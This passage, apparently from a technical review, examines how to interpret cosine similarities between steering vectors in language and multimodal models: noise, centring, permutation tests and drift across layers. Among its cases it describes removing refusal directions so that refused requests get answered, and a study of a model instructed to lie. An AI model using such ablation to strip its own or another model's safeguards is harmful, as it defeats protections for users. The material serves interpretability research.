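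They could also check whether a cosine below 1 reflects a real difference by subtracting one unit vector from the other and projecting new patients onto the remainder. If both vectors estimate the same direction, the remainder is mostly noise, and the projection should not separate the high-cost prompts from the low-cost ones. If it does separate them, the vectors differ in something that the model represents consistently.

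### Shared inputs can raise a cosine

The correction for noise assumes that the errors in the two vectors are unrelated. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) states this assumption for a similar correction. The assumption fails when both vectors come from the same prompts, because any oddity in those prompts affects both.

Shared noise can raise the cosine between two steering vectors even when the true directions of their concepts are perpendicular. Suppose again that each vector is the sum of a true difference and remaining noise, both of length 1. If the noise is identical in the two vectors, their dot product is 1 and their cosine is 0.5. If the vectors share only their negative examples, and these contribute half of the noise, the cosine is 0.25. Collecting more prompts would lower both figures, but we can't tell from a single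 cosine of 0.25 or 0.5 whether it came from shared noise or from similar concepts.

This can happen in a multimodal model when researchers use the same images to build vectors for two behaviours. A text vector and an image vector from separate datasets have no prompts in common, so noise usually lowers their cosine. When two vectors do share prompts, researchers can correct for this by computing one vector from the first half of the prompts and the other from the second half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two cosines. They should compare the result with the split-half cosine without the Spearman–Brown correction, because each vector uses half of the data.

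Varshney's comparison of compressed models shows both effects. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Varshney tested whether the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B persists after quantization, using the same 89 prompts per class throughout.

| Weights | Cosine with the uncompressed model's direction | Split-half cosine within the compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.9999 | 0.983 |
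| 4 bits | 0.965 | 0.980 |

The 8-bit cosine is higher than the split-half cosine because the two directions share almost all of their noise. The 4-bit cosine is lower despite the shared prompts, by about three times the split-half cosine's standard deviation of 0.005. So the 4-bit direction has changed, although 0.965 would look like near-perfect agreement without the split-half cosine for comparison. For the 8-bit model, Varshney reports only that the test detected no change, since it would miss a gap smaller than about 0.01. An earlier study reported a cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions in Llama-2-7B before and after compression, but Varshney argues that this figure can't count as evidence that the direction survived because the study did not give the number of prompts.

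### Pairwise cosines and cosines to the mean

Researchers also use cosines to measure how closely the pair differences used to compute one vector align. They can average the cosines between every two differences (pairwise) or the cosines between each difference and the mean difference. Braun defines both averages, which give different numbers for the same data.

Scale each of the n differences to a length of 1, call them u₁ to uₙ, and let m be their mean.

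1. The squared length of the mean, m · m, is the average of uᵢ · uⱼ over all i and j. This is the average pairwise cosine, including the cosine of each vector with itself.
2. The cosine between uᵢ and the mean is (uᵢ · m)/‖m‖. Averaging over i replaces uᵢ with m, which gives (m · m)/‖m‖ = ‖m‖.
3. The average cosine to the mean is therefore ‖m‖, and its square is the average pairwise cosine.

In the example with (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with the mean. The pairwise cosines are 0.8 between the two differences and 1 for each with itself, so they average 0.9, which is 0.95 squared. The gap between the two measures is wider when agreement is weaker. An average cosine of 0.3 with the mean corresponds to an average pairwise cosine of only 0.09, so a study that reports 0.3 and another that reports 0.09 may have found the same level of agreement. The relation is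 only approximate when the differences have unequal lengths, because longer ones then count for more in the mean.

Low pairwise cosines do not rule out a stable vector. If the differences have similar lengths and an average cosine of p, leaving out each one's cosine with itself, two vectors from separate sets of n pairs have an expected cosine of

np / (1 + (n − 1)p)

With p = 0.1 and 100 pairs, the formula gives 0.92. In the noise example, p is about 0.01, so the result is again 0.5. The formula also fits Braun's finding that vectors settle after fewer pairs for behaviours that are easier to steer, since the differences for those behaviours agree more.

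When an input's vector is compared with a mean, the mean should exclude that input, because otherwise the vector is partly compared with itself. If n unit vectors are all perpendicular to each other, each still has a cosine of 1/√n with their mean, which is 0.32 for 10 vectors and 0.1 for 100. With 4,096 dimensions, 0.1 is six times the random baseline, so unrelated vectors can look similar. Gangloff had between 35 and 90 texts for each concept and left each text out of the concept's vector when scoring that text. Liu and colleagues compared each patient with the average of the other 767. Excluding an input only requires subtracting its vector from the stored total, without running the model again.

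### Anisotropy and centring

Raw activations often have high cosines with each other whatever their content, a tendency called anisotropy. For example, suppose every activation is the sum of a constant vector c of length 3 and an input-dependent part of length 1. If the input-dependent parts are perpendicular to c and to each other, the activations for two unrelated inputs have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.9. Centring, or subtracting the average activation before taking the cosine, removes c and lowers the cosine to 0. Zeng and colleagues found cosines of about 0.75 between random activations of the same modality in a unified multimodal model.

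A difference in means has no such problem with a constant offset:

(c + x⁺) − (c + x⁻) = x⁺ − x⁻

Centring the activations therefore leaves the steering vector unchanged. Subtraction removes an offset only if the positive and negative examples share it. If every positive example contains an image and every negative example is plain text, the modality gap (the separation between image and text activations) stays in the vector. Centring still matters when comparing a single activation with a steering vector, and the mean should come from inputs of the same kind, such as neutral images if the activation comes from an image.

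Steering vectors can also have a large component in common because many studies subtract the same baseline texts from the examples of every concept. Each vector then contains whatever separates the concepts as a group from that baseline. In Gangloff's text-only models, vectors built this way for different mathematical concepts had an average cosine of about 0.7 to 0.8, because much of each vector represented mathematics in general. Subtracting the average over all the concepts instead lowered the average cosine to about 0.

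Centring forces the average similarity close to zero, so a value near zero is not a finding. Better evidence is that the centred vectors were more informative. In the smaller model, using them to classify a text's subject as a special case of a given concept or unrelated to it gave a score of 0.90, compared with 0.63 for vectors built against non-mathematical texts, where 0.5 is chance.

Centring over only a few concepts pushes the cosines between their vectors below zero. If k vectors have equal lengths and add up to zero, their average cosine with each other is −1/(k − 1). This is −0.007 for the 136 concepts in this comparison, but −0.5 for three concepts. With only two concepts, the centred vectors point in exactly opposite directions, whatever the concepts are.

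### Reporting a cosine

A label permutation test is stricter than a comparison with random directions. It swaps the positive and negative labels in randomly selected pairs, which flips the sign of those differences, and then recomputes the vector. The new vector comes from the same data and method, but with random labels.

One might expect these permuted vectors to be nearly perpendicular to the original. In Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues found that their cosines with the original had a standard deviation of 0.58, and a quarter were above 0.5. The differences varied largely along one line, and flipping some of their signs leaves the average near that line. The permuted vector is usually much shorter, but the cosine ignores length. The standard deviation is roughly

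A = (typical length of a pair difference along the original vector) / (typical full length of a pair difference)

where "typical" means the root mean square. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them does not solve the problem. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation was never below 0.44.

The permuted vectors also steered the model, and those with higher cosines to the original had larger effects (rank correlation 0.94). So a permutation test compares a steering vector with others that are also related to the behaviour, and a good steering vector can fail it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines along with the test's result.

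Suppose that a text vector and an image vector for danger, each from 200 pairs and with 4,096 dimensions, have a cosine of 0.40. A useful report of that figure would follow four steps:

1. Give the baseline. Here it is 0.016, so 0.40 is far from chance. State the layer, the token position and the number of pairs as well, and for a figure averaged over layers, whether the average was taken over vectors or cosines.
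2. Give the split-half cosine of each vector. If both are 0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.67 for the full vectors. The highest cosine to expect is then 0.67, and the estimate of the true cosine is 0.40/0.67 = 0.6. This holds only if the two vectors share no prompts.
3. Use held-out inputs. Leave each input out of any mean that it is compared with, and check that the text vector separates dangerous from harmless images that played no part in building either vector.
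4. Permute the labels of the image pairs, rebuild the image vector and take its cosine with the text vector, a thousand times or so. If 200 of the 1,000 permuted vectors have a cosine of 0.40 or more, the original figure may reflect the few dimensions in which the activations vary most rather than a shared representation of danger.

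## Do different inputs and behaviours give the same vector?

Vectors for the same behaviour are usually similar across inputs, and more similar than vectors for different behaviours. But most studies change the wording of their examples along with the behaviour, so a low cosine between two behaviours can partly reflect the wording. The most direct multimodal evidence comes from Parekh and colleagues, who computed a separate vector for every query in LLaVA-1.5.

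### One vector per query

The 1,531 queries from MM-SafetyBench cover nine scenarios about harmful activities and three about legal, financial and health advice. The team used the prompt-to-steer recipe at layer 15, with one pair of completions for harmful activities, one for legal and financial advice, and one for health advice.

The average cosine similarity was very high between vectors from the same pair of completions and very low between vectors from different pairs. Part of this gap was unavoidable by design, because all queries of one kind ended in the same two completions and the team read the activations at the last token of each. Completions for different kinds of query differed in wording as well as in the behaviour they described.

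A second experiment used the same harmful-activity completions for every query. The resulting vectors were all fairly similar, so much of the difference between the three kinds probably came from the completions rather than from the images and questions.

The remaining variation was partly systematic. The team plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together. The vectors formed imperfect clusters by scenario. Distances between clusters in such a plot mean little, but the clustering shows that the query affects its vector in a consistent way.

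### What an average cosine of 0.73 can hide

The vectors for individual queries had an average cosine of 0.73 with their mean. If the vectors have equal lengths, the average pairwise cosine is 0.73 squared, or about 0.53. This average could come from vectors that are all moderately similar to each other, or from a few tight groups that point in different directions.

The low similarity between kinds suggests that the vectors form tight groups. For illustration, suppose three quarters of the vectors are for harmful activities, a sixth for legal and financial advice, and a twelfth for health advice, and that the cosine is 0.9 between vectors of the same kind and 0 between vectors of different kinds.

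1. The average pairwise cosine is 0.9 × (0.75² + 0.167² + 0.083²) ≈ 0.54.
2. The average cosine with the mean is the square root of this, about 0.73, which matches the measured value.
3. For a kind that makes up a share p of the vectors, the cosine with the mean is 0.9p/0.73. This is 0.92 for harmful activities, 0.20 for legal and financial advice, and 0.10 for health advice.

In this example, the mean is a good vector for harmful activities but a poor one for everything else, even though the average of 0.73 looks fairly high.

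### How the choice of vector affects steering

Parekh and colleagues tested several vectors on the held-out fifth of the queries. They chose the steering strength separately for each method and allowed answer quality to fall by at most 10%. The expert-referral score is the share of answers to advice questions that recommend a human professional.

| Added at layer 15 | Unsafe score | Unsafe score, thresholds from 0.9 | Expert referrals |
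|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.276 | 0.204 | 25.0% |
| Random vector of matched length | 0.183 | 0.112 | 22.4% |
| Mean over all three kinds | 0.161 | 0.102 | 32.9% |
| Mean from harmful-activity completions only | 0.089 | 0.041 | 27.6% |
| Vector predicted for each query | 0.082 | 0.034 | 39.5% |
| Vector computed for each query | 0.094 | 0.042 | 38.2% |

The last row is only a reference, because it requires someone to choose suitable completions for each new query.

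The mean over all three kinds was only slightly better than a random vector at preventing unsafe answers. The team attributes this to its mixing three different directions. It may also have changed the activations less, since averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. It reduced answer quality less than the harmful-activity mean did (to 6.61, compared with 6.42).

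A single well-chosen vector, the harmful-activity mean, was enough for preventing harm. Its result of 0.089 was not significantly different from the 0.082 for the predicted vectors (p = 0.75).

The predicted vectors' advantage is in expert referrals. In an example from the conference slides by Parekh and colleagues, a user asks for advice on a financial activity named in the image. The model describes a sailing ship and warns against risky investments when steered with the harmful-activity mean, but recommends a financial adviser when steered with the predicted vector.

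The evidence for this advantage is weaker than it looks from the percentages. All six referral scores are consistent with a test set of 76 advice questions. If that is its size, the gap between 39.5% and 27.6% is nine answers. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight if the two sets of answers were independent samples. The score is also based only on a search for phrases such as "consult a" or "medical care", so it can include answers that mention medical care without recommending a professional.

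It is also unclear whether each query needs its own vector. If most of the variation is between the three kinds of query, choosing one of three fixed vectors according to the kind of query might work as well. The study did not test this.

### When the average vector fails

The mean vector did not reduce hallucination on POPE, where half of the 9,000 questions are about objects absent from the image. In the three subsets, these objects are chosen at random, from common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy.

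| Vector added | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| Random direction | 83.7% | 80.1% | 71.2% |
| Mean | 83.5% | 78.4% | 76.2% |
| Predicted for each question | 87.7% | 83.8% | 79.2% |
| Computed for each question | 89.9% | 88.3% | 83.4% |

Parekh and colleagues attribute the mean's failure to the variety of objects in the questions. The way they built the vectors suggests another reason. Each vector is the activation for the correct answer minus the activation for the incorrect one, so it points from "no" to "yes" when the object is present and from "yes" to "no" when it is absent. With equal numbers of both cases, the yes/no component cancels in the mean.

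The vectors in the last row depend on knowing the correct answer, so their high accuracy is unsurprising. The predicted vectors are more informative because the auxiliary network that produces them receives only the model's activation at the end of the question. Their success suggests that this activation contains information about the correct answer that the unsteered model does not fully use. The gain was smaller when the model freely described 500 photographs, with two measures of hallucination each falling by only about one percentage point.

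### Agreement as a predictor of reliability

Steering with the mean vector worked for harmful activities, where the individual vectors pointed in similar directions, but failed for POPE, where they probably did not. This fits Braun's comparison of 36 behaviours in the text-only Llama 2 7B Chat, which included questions such as whether the model would take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

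For each behaviour, Braun computed a vector from 250 contrastive pairs at layer 13 and tested it on 500 new questions. The outcome was the change in the model's preference for the answer that matches the behaviour:

change = (score of matching answer − score of other answer) with steering − the same difference without steering

The scores are logits, the numbers the model converts into probabilities. A negative change means steering pushed the model the wrong way on that question.

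When a behaviour's pair differences agreed more closely, steering produced larger average changes and pushed fewer questions the wrong way. The pair differences pointed in similar directions for the six most steerable behaviours but were scattered for the six least steerable, with some perpendicular to the vector.

A likely explanation is that each input has its own best steering direction, which its pair difference approximates. If the steering vector's cosine similarity with that direction is close to zero, most of the steering is irrelevant to that input, and if it is negative, the steering works against the behaviour.

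Braun also measured how well the vector separates positive from negative activations:

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(average of the two variances)

The means and variances are computed from the activations' positions along the steering vector. A higher d′ means less overlap between the two groups, and it also predicted better steering. Unlike the cosine with individual differences, d′ does not depend on how positive and negative examples are paired.

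These correlations come from one model at one layer, with multiple-choice questions in a shared format. Agreement is harder to interpret when formats differ. Giving every query the same completions, as in the LLaVA-1.5 study, can raise agreement without making the model's representation of the behaviour more consistent.

### Refusal directions for different kinds of request

Models may refuse a request because it is harmful, lacks necessary information or requires an ability that the model does not have. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven categories of request in three text-only models. For each direction, they contrasted 32 requests that the model should decline with 32 harmless ones. The table gives some of the cosines in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20.

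| Two categories of request | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Help with crimes, hate speech | 0.92 |
| Help with crimes, professional advice | 0.80 |
| Unanswerable questions, unsupported abilities | 0.80 |
| Professional advice, unsupported abilities | 0.62 |
| Help with crimes, unsupported abilities | 0.48 |
| General harmful requests, questions that treat the model as a person | 0.23 |
| General harmful requests, incomplete requests | 0.13 |

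The directions fall into two groups, one for safety and content rules and the other for missing abilities or information. Directions within a group are more alike than directions from different groups.

At a steering strength of 100, each of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. Refusal rates this high make differences between the directions hard to see. At a strength of 30, over-refusal ranged from 38% for several of the ability and information categories to 82% for professional advice.

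The directions also produced different kinds of refusal. When a user asked how to steal money from an old lady, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma reply that it was an AI and could not steal. The direction from incomplete requests made it say that it did not understand, and the direction from requests for help with crimes made it say that stealing is wrong.

Steering Gemma with the direction from questions that treat the model as a person made it cite its own limits in response to all 25 harmful requests. In Qwen-7B, the direction from the same category mostly produced refusals on safety grounds (64%), so the link between direction and refusal style is clearer in some models than in others.

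### Vectors for different cues

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares vectors for one behaviour in different contexts. Each vector is meant to make the model mention, in its written reasoning, a cue in the prompt that points to a wrong answer. The four cues were a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about the grading code and an unethically obtained tip. The three models accept images, but the prompts contained only text.

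In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for the professor, metadata and tip cues had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other. The vector for the grading cue had cosine similarities of −0.13 to −0.20 with the other three. But the vectors came from different layers, ranging from layer 7 for the grading cue to layer 41, because each came from the layer where a linear probe performed best for that cue.

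*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* also reports vectors built at one middle layer from template responses that either mention the cue or ignore it. In Gemma-3 12B, all the cosines between these vectors were between 0.81 and 0.94, including those for the grading cue. The average cosine was 0.88 in Gemma-3 4B and 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B. The grading cue's earlier mismatch may therefore have been due to the layer used for its vector. However, this comparison also used templates instead of the model's own responses, and similar wording across the templates could have raised the cosines.

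The effect of steering in Gemma-3 12B depended much more on the cue in the test question than on the cue used to build the vector. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.87 with the effect of the test cue's own vector, but at only 0.11 with its effect on the cue it was built from. The 0.87 is too high because both effects were measured against the same unsteered answers. It fell to 0.41 when the effects were measured on separate halves of the test questions, partly because the smaller samples were noisier.

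### Separate mechanisms, or different prompts and noise?

Noise cannot explain the low cosines between refusal directions. Joad and colleagues drew small samples from nearly 12,000 harmful requests that the model refused and about 8,000 harmless ones that it answered. Directions computed from 32 requests of each kind had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the full set. Two such directions should therefore have a cosine of about 0.96², or 0.92, with each other, and a separate split-half test also gave 0.92. Noise of this size would reduce a true cosine of 1 to about 0.92, not to 0.13.

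Noise more plausibly explains some of the low cosines between cue vectors. On the dataset used to compare the cues, the probes used to select the layers scored only 0.61 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. For one cue, only 41 responses from Qwen-3.5 9B mentioned it. Without split-half cosines for these vectors, we can't tell how much of the difference between them is real.

Differences between prompts probably explain part of the refusal results. The four categories for missing abilities or information all came from one dataset, CoCoNot. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the direction for CoCoNot's harmful requests, but only 0.24 with the direction for those from another dataset, WildGuardMix. Both sets of harmful requests call for refusal on safety grounds, so the gap suggests that the directions also represent something about each dataset's style or content.

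But the dataset is only part of the explanation. The direction for CoCoNot's harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the direction for help with crimes, which came from a third dataset, and at most 0.72 with that of any other CoCoNot category. The team also labelled the subject of every request and found that each category covered many subjects.

They then rewrote requests to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, and built new directions from the rewritten requests. When they rewrote safety requests as requests for abilities the model lacks, Gemma cited its own limits in 26 of 50 steered replies, compared with 6 without steering. Three rewrites towards safety had smaller effects, raising the number of safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two other rewrites had no measurable effect.

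A refusal direction can also reflect harm more than refusal. The team built one direction by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered. They built another by contrasting harmless requests that it refused with harmless requests that it answered. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.10. Their split-half cosines were 0.92 and 0.77, so correcting for noise gives 0.10/√(0.92 × 0.77) ≈ 0.12. Most of the first direction therefore reflects something other than the difference between refused and answered harmless requests.

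To test whether the model relies on separate directions, the team removed one direction at a time from its activations. If all refusals depended on a single direction, removing it should stop them all. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one category turned at most 14% of refusals into answers. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all eleven categories did so for 46% on average over five random samples.

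The choice of prompts had an equally large effect, which weakens this apparent evidence for separate mechanisms. One direction from WildGuardMix removed 2% of refusals, while another, from a differently selected set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the same dataset, removed 76%. The mixed directions used the same 32 harmless requests as the second direction, so their advantage over the single-category directions may come partly from those requests rather than from the variety of refusals.

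Even a cosine near zero does not establish that two vectors work through separate mechanisms. In the study of cues, two of the methods used gradient descent to find a vector that made chosen responses more likely. For the professor cue on one dataset, these vectors had cosines between -0.04 and 0.04 with the vectors from differences in means. Yet on the dataset where steering worked best, all four methods had similar effects, raising the share of Gemma-3 12B's responses that mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points.

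Two nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect if they share a small component that affects later layers. Suppose only one direction, w, affects the behaviour, and two unit vectors each have a cosine of 0.2 with w. If the rest of one vector is unrelated to the rest of the other, the expected cosine between the two full vectors is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. At the same steering strength, both vectors move the activation equally far along w.

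## How does a vector change with depth, and why are early layers noisy?

A concept's steering vector usually points in a similar direction at neighbouring layers, but vectors for the same concept eight layers apart can be almost perpendicular. The cosine similarities between different concepts' vectors at the same layer tend to change much less with depth. Vectors from the first few layers are often noisy because the token that researchers usually read has not yet received much information from the rest of the input. Almost all of these measurements come from language models tested on text, but the explanation for early noise also applies to models that take images.

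### One concept at different layers

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for risk-taking from four models with 28 to 34 layers, using nine methods, such as contrasting instructions to take or avoid risks. They compared each direction with its versions at other layers in roughly the middle half of the network. The absolute cosine, which ignores the sign, fell from about 0.5 between layers two apart to near chance between layers eight apart.

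Gangloff found slower change in four text-only models. The cosine similarity between a mathematical concept's vectors at adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90, and similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers.

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception, through 29 text-only models. At each layer, Henry divided the distance between the averages of the positive and negative groups by the spread within the groups. This score rises and falls with depth, and each peak marks a region where the model separates the two groups well. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) introduced such regions to track how a concept forms, which a vector from a single layer can't show. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the mean absolute cosine between the directions at the start and end of a region was 0.285. The absolute cosine was below 0.5 for 91.5% of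 the 493 combinations of model and concept, and below 0.1 for 15.4%.

| Study | Layers compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Two apart | about 0.5 (absolute) |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Eight apart | near chance (absolute) |
| Gangloff | Adjacent | 0.88–0.90 |
| Gangloff | Four apart | 0.58–0.79 |
| Henry | Start and end of a region | 0.285 (absolute) |

### Why the direction drifts

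Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a difference in means is also a running sum:

v_l = v_0 + δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_l

Here v_0 is the average difference between the positive and negative inputs before the first layer, at the chosen token position. Each δ_k is the average difference between the updates that layer k makes for the two groups. The vector changes direction whenever a layer adds a δ_k that isn't parallel to the sum so far.

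If each update is perpendicular to everything before it, the cosine between adjacent layers depends only on the length of the update relative to the existing vector. The cosine between two more distant layers is then the product of the adjacent-layer cosines between them.

| Cosine between adjacent layers | Relative length of each update | Cosine four layers apart | Cosine eight layers apart |
|---|---|---|---|
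| 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The first row roughly matches the risk-taking directions, since 0.71 squared is 0.5. The second row is close to Gangloff's figures. But in the first row the vector would become 16 times longer over eight layers. If the real vectors grow less than that, later layers must also remove part of what earlier layers added.

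A vector's direction can appear stable from one layer to the next because the vector has grown long compared with each new update. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 between adjacent late layers for an analogy-making direction in two text-only models (layers 32–41 in Gemma-2-9B and 26–31 in a Llama model). Even with a cosine of 0.95 between adjacent layers, the similarity could fall to about 0.63 over nine layers.

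The drift is not just an arbitrary change of coordinates. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so all layers share the same coordinates. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites a proof that researchers can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes. But the same rotation applies to every layer, so it leaves the cosines between layers unchanged. The paper also cites an experiment in which deleting or swapping adjacent layers preserved 72–95% of a model's prediction accuracy, which suggests that neighbouring layers use similar directions.

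### The pseudo-concept control

Gangloff tested whether the drift depended on the concepts by building 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from all the topics. A pseudo-concept's vector represents only what those texts happen to have in common, yet its cosines between layers were the same as those of the real concepts.

Vectors computed from random groups of texts, which represent no concept, drift with depth in the same way as concept vectors, and their cosine between adjacent layers also reaches 0.88 to 0.90. So we can't conclude from a falling cosine that the model is transforming a particular concept, or from a high cosine between adjacent layers that it represents the concept.

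The control also shows that noise can persist from layer to layer. Gangloff used the same texts at every layer, so their accidental features affected all the vectors for a concept. The split-half cosine in the middle layers was about 0.70, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.82 for vectors from all the texts. If the noise at two layers were unrelated, the expected cosine between their vectors could not exceed 0.82, but the measured cosines were higher.

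Dividing such a cosine by the reliability would therefore overcorrect. It is better to compute the two layers' vectors from different halves of the texts, as with two concepts that share prompts. The cosine should then be near zero for a pseudo-concept, while any similarity between a real concept's true directions at the two layers should remain.

### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from the number of layers. In Henry's data, the average change per layer, measured as 1 minus the absolute cosine, was 0.586 in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and 0.118 in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. A shallow model has fewer steps to make the same overall change, so eight layers cover more of that change in GPT-2 than in Gemma-2-9B.

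The studies also cover different parts of the network. Kocielnik and colleagues started about a quarter of the way through, whereas Henry's regions together cover the full depth. Each concept has an average of 2.2 regions per model, and one of them always begins at the first layer. Henry averaged over each concept's regions before averaging over concepts and models, so the regions that begin at the first layer have slightly more than half of the weight in the 0.285 average. The starting directions of these regions are the most likely to reflect noise or individual words.

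Henry's figure also depends on how finely the procedure divides the network. Regions that spanned more layers had lower cosines (correlation −0.53), because the direction had more layers over which to change. Weighting every region equally, instead of every combination of concept and model, raises the mean from 0.285 to 0.342.

Noise probably explains only part of the low cosine of 0.285. Henry measured split-half cosines at the layer where separation peaks. Seven of the models averaged 0.970, but an eighth, Gemma-2-2B, reached only 0.760. He did not measure them at the start of a region, where vectors are probably noisier. But if the true direction never changed, reliability there would have to be about 0.285²/0.98, or 0.08, to produce such a low cosine, and probably lower still because both vectors come from the same texts. Reliability that low is conceivable at the first layer but unlikely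 for regions that begin halfway through a network. However, a split-half test can't rule out the general drift that also affects pseudo-concepts.

The method used to build a vector may matter as much as the model. One of the nine risk-taking methods was an exception, with absolute cosines of about 0.4 to 0.5 even between vectors 14 to 16 layers apart. It averaged activations over the model's own responses, while most of the others used the last token of a prompt. Three of the cue vectors for Gemma-3 12B in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* also came from the model's responses, and they pointed in fairly similar directions although their layers ranged from 12 to 41.

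One possible reason is that an average over a response contains vocabulary differences from the start, which persist in the running sum, while the last token of a prompt starts without them. This is only a hypothesis, since the two studies differ in many other ways.

### What happens to a vector after it is added

A vector added at an early layer also changes as it passes through later layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2026), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues studied this in two text-only models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each layer, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate vector that improved the model's mathematics, rather than taking a difference in means.

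The team added one vector at a time and recorded how it shifted the activations at every later layer. In the Qwen model, the shift at the next layer was nearly the same across tokens, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average shift. It varied more at subsequent layers, but the cosine stayed above 0.3. The shift was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at the later layer, so the early vector had not simply become the later one.

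Even so, most of these vectors had similar effects by the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors added at different layers before the last produced average shifts at the final layer that had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other. The vector added at the last layer produced a shift with a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

### Relations between concepts

Steering vectors can change direction completely between layers while the angles between them stay the same. Suppose the unit vectors for two concepts are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) at one layer, and both turn by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), at a later layer. Each vector has a cosine of 0 with its earlier version, but the cosine between the two vectors is 0.6 at both layers.

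Representational similarity analysis tests for this kind of stability by computing the cosine between every pair of concept vectors at one layer, doing the same at another layer, and correlating the two sets. Gangloff found correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers, from about a quarter of the depth to the second-to-last layer.

He also tested whether the vectors turn together between layers. He used 75% of the concepts to fit a single angle-preserving transformation from one layer to another. He then applied it to the remaining concepts and compared the results with those concepts' actual vectors at the second layer.

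| Distance between layers | Cosine without the transformation | Cosine with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Four layers | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

Much of the drift is therefore common to all concepts. The rest may be specific to each concept, or the change may not be a pure rotation. Gangloff notes that reusing the same texts at every layer can inflate the correlations and the fit of the transformation.

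Some relations could also change even with a correlation of 0.98. If the comparison covers the 136 concepts used to measure separation, it includes 9,180 pairs, and a few dozen could change substantially with little effect on the correlation. If every cosine halved, the correlation would be 1, because it depends on the pattern of the cosines and not on their overall level.

In the risk-taking study, Kocielnik and colleagues compared their nine methods at each layer and found that the cosines changed with depth. The type of method explained 60% of the variation in the cosines, relative depth added 4.5% and the choice of model 0.6%. Depth mattered more for related methods. The cosines between directions from different task instructions rose between about a quarter and half of the way through the model, then levelled off. At every depth tested, directions that changed the model's behaviour were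 nearly perpendicular to directions that changed only its answers to questionnaires.

Yang and colleagues computed the direction from false to true statements in the text-only Llama-3.1-8B twice, once with the model instructed to be honest and once with it instructed to lie. In the earliest layers, activations under the two instructions largely overlapped. True and false statements then separated, and the two directions were almost parallel. From around layer 9 of 32, the two directions diverged, becoming perpendicular and then nearly opposite.

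A rotation shared by all vectors cannot produce this result, because it would preserve the angle between the two directions. The team saw the same pattern when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion or judge left and right from another person's position. They also copied the average outputs of a few attention heads from the lying runs into the honest runs. This pushed the answers towards lying and made the direction turn, while copying the outputs of the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either. The heads may cause both changes separately, so the experiment does not show that the turn causes the lying.

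Relations between concepts are therefore stable when the model reads texts under the same conditions, but an instruction can reverse a relation. A truth vector taken from the late layers in runs where the model is honest would point in the wrong direction when the model is lying.

### Averaging over layers

Researchers can compute a single cosine for a whole network by taking the cosine between two concepts' vectors at each layer and averaging the results, or by averaging each concept's vectors over the layers and then taking one cosine. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the two methods gave results that differed about eightfold on their data.

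Averaging the vectors first gives more weight to layers with longer vectors. Suppose two concepts have a cosine of 0.8 at layer 5, where both vectors have length 1, and a cosine of 0.1 at layer 25, where both have length 10. Suppose also that vectors from different layers are perpendicular. The average of the two cosines is 0.45. Averaging the vectors first gives

(1 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.1) / (1 + 100) ≈ 0.11

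This is almost entirely the value from layer 25.

Changes of sign between layers cause another problem. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.6 at one layer and −0.6 at another, their average absolute cosine is 0.6. Averaging each vector across the two layers first gives a cosine of 0, again assuming that vectors from different layers are perpendicular.

Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the eightfold gap to averaging vectors that are nearly perpendicular across layers, but this can't be the whole explanation. The vectors in the first example are perpendicular across layers too, yet both conventions would give 0.45 if those vectors all had length 1. The team scaled its vectors to length 1 and averaged absolute cosines, so changes of sign may have contributed.

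Taking cosines within each layer avoids these problems and compares directions from the same point in the model's computation. An average across layers can still hide a reversal like the one in the lying experiment, because signed cosines near 1 and −1 would partly cancel, but a plot of the cosine against depth would show it. When the plot covers several models, relative depth is a better scale than layer number, because layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B.

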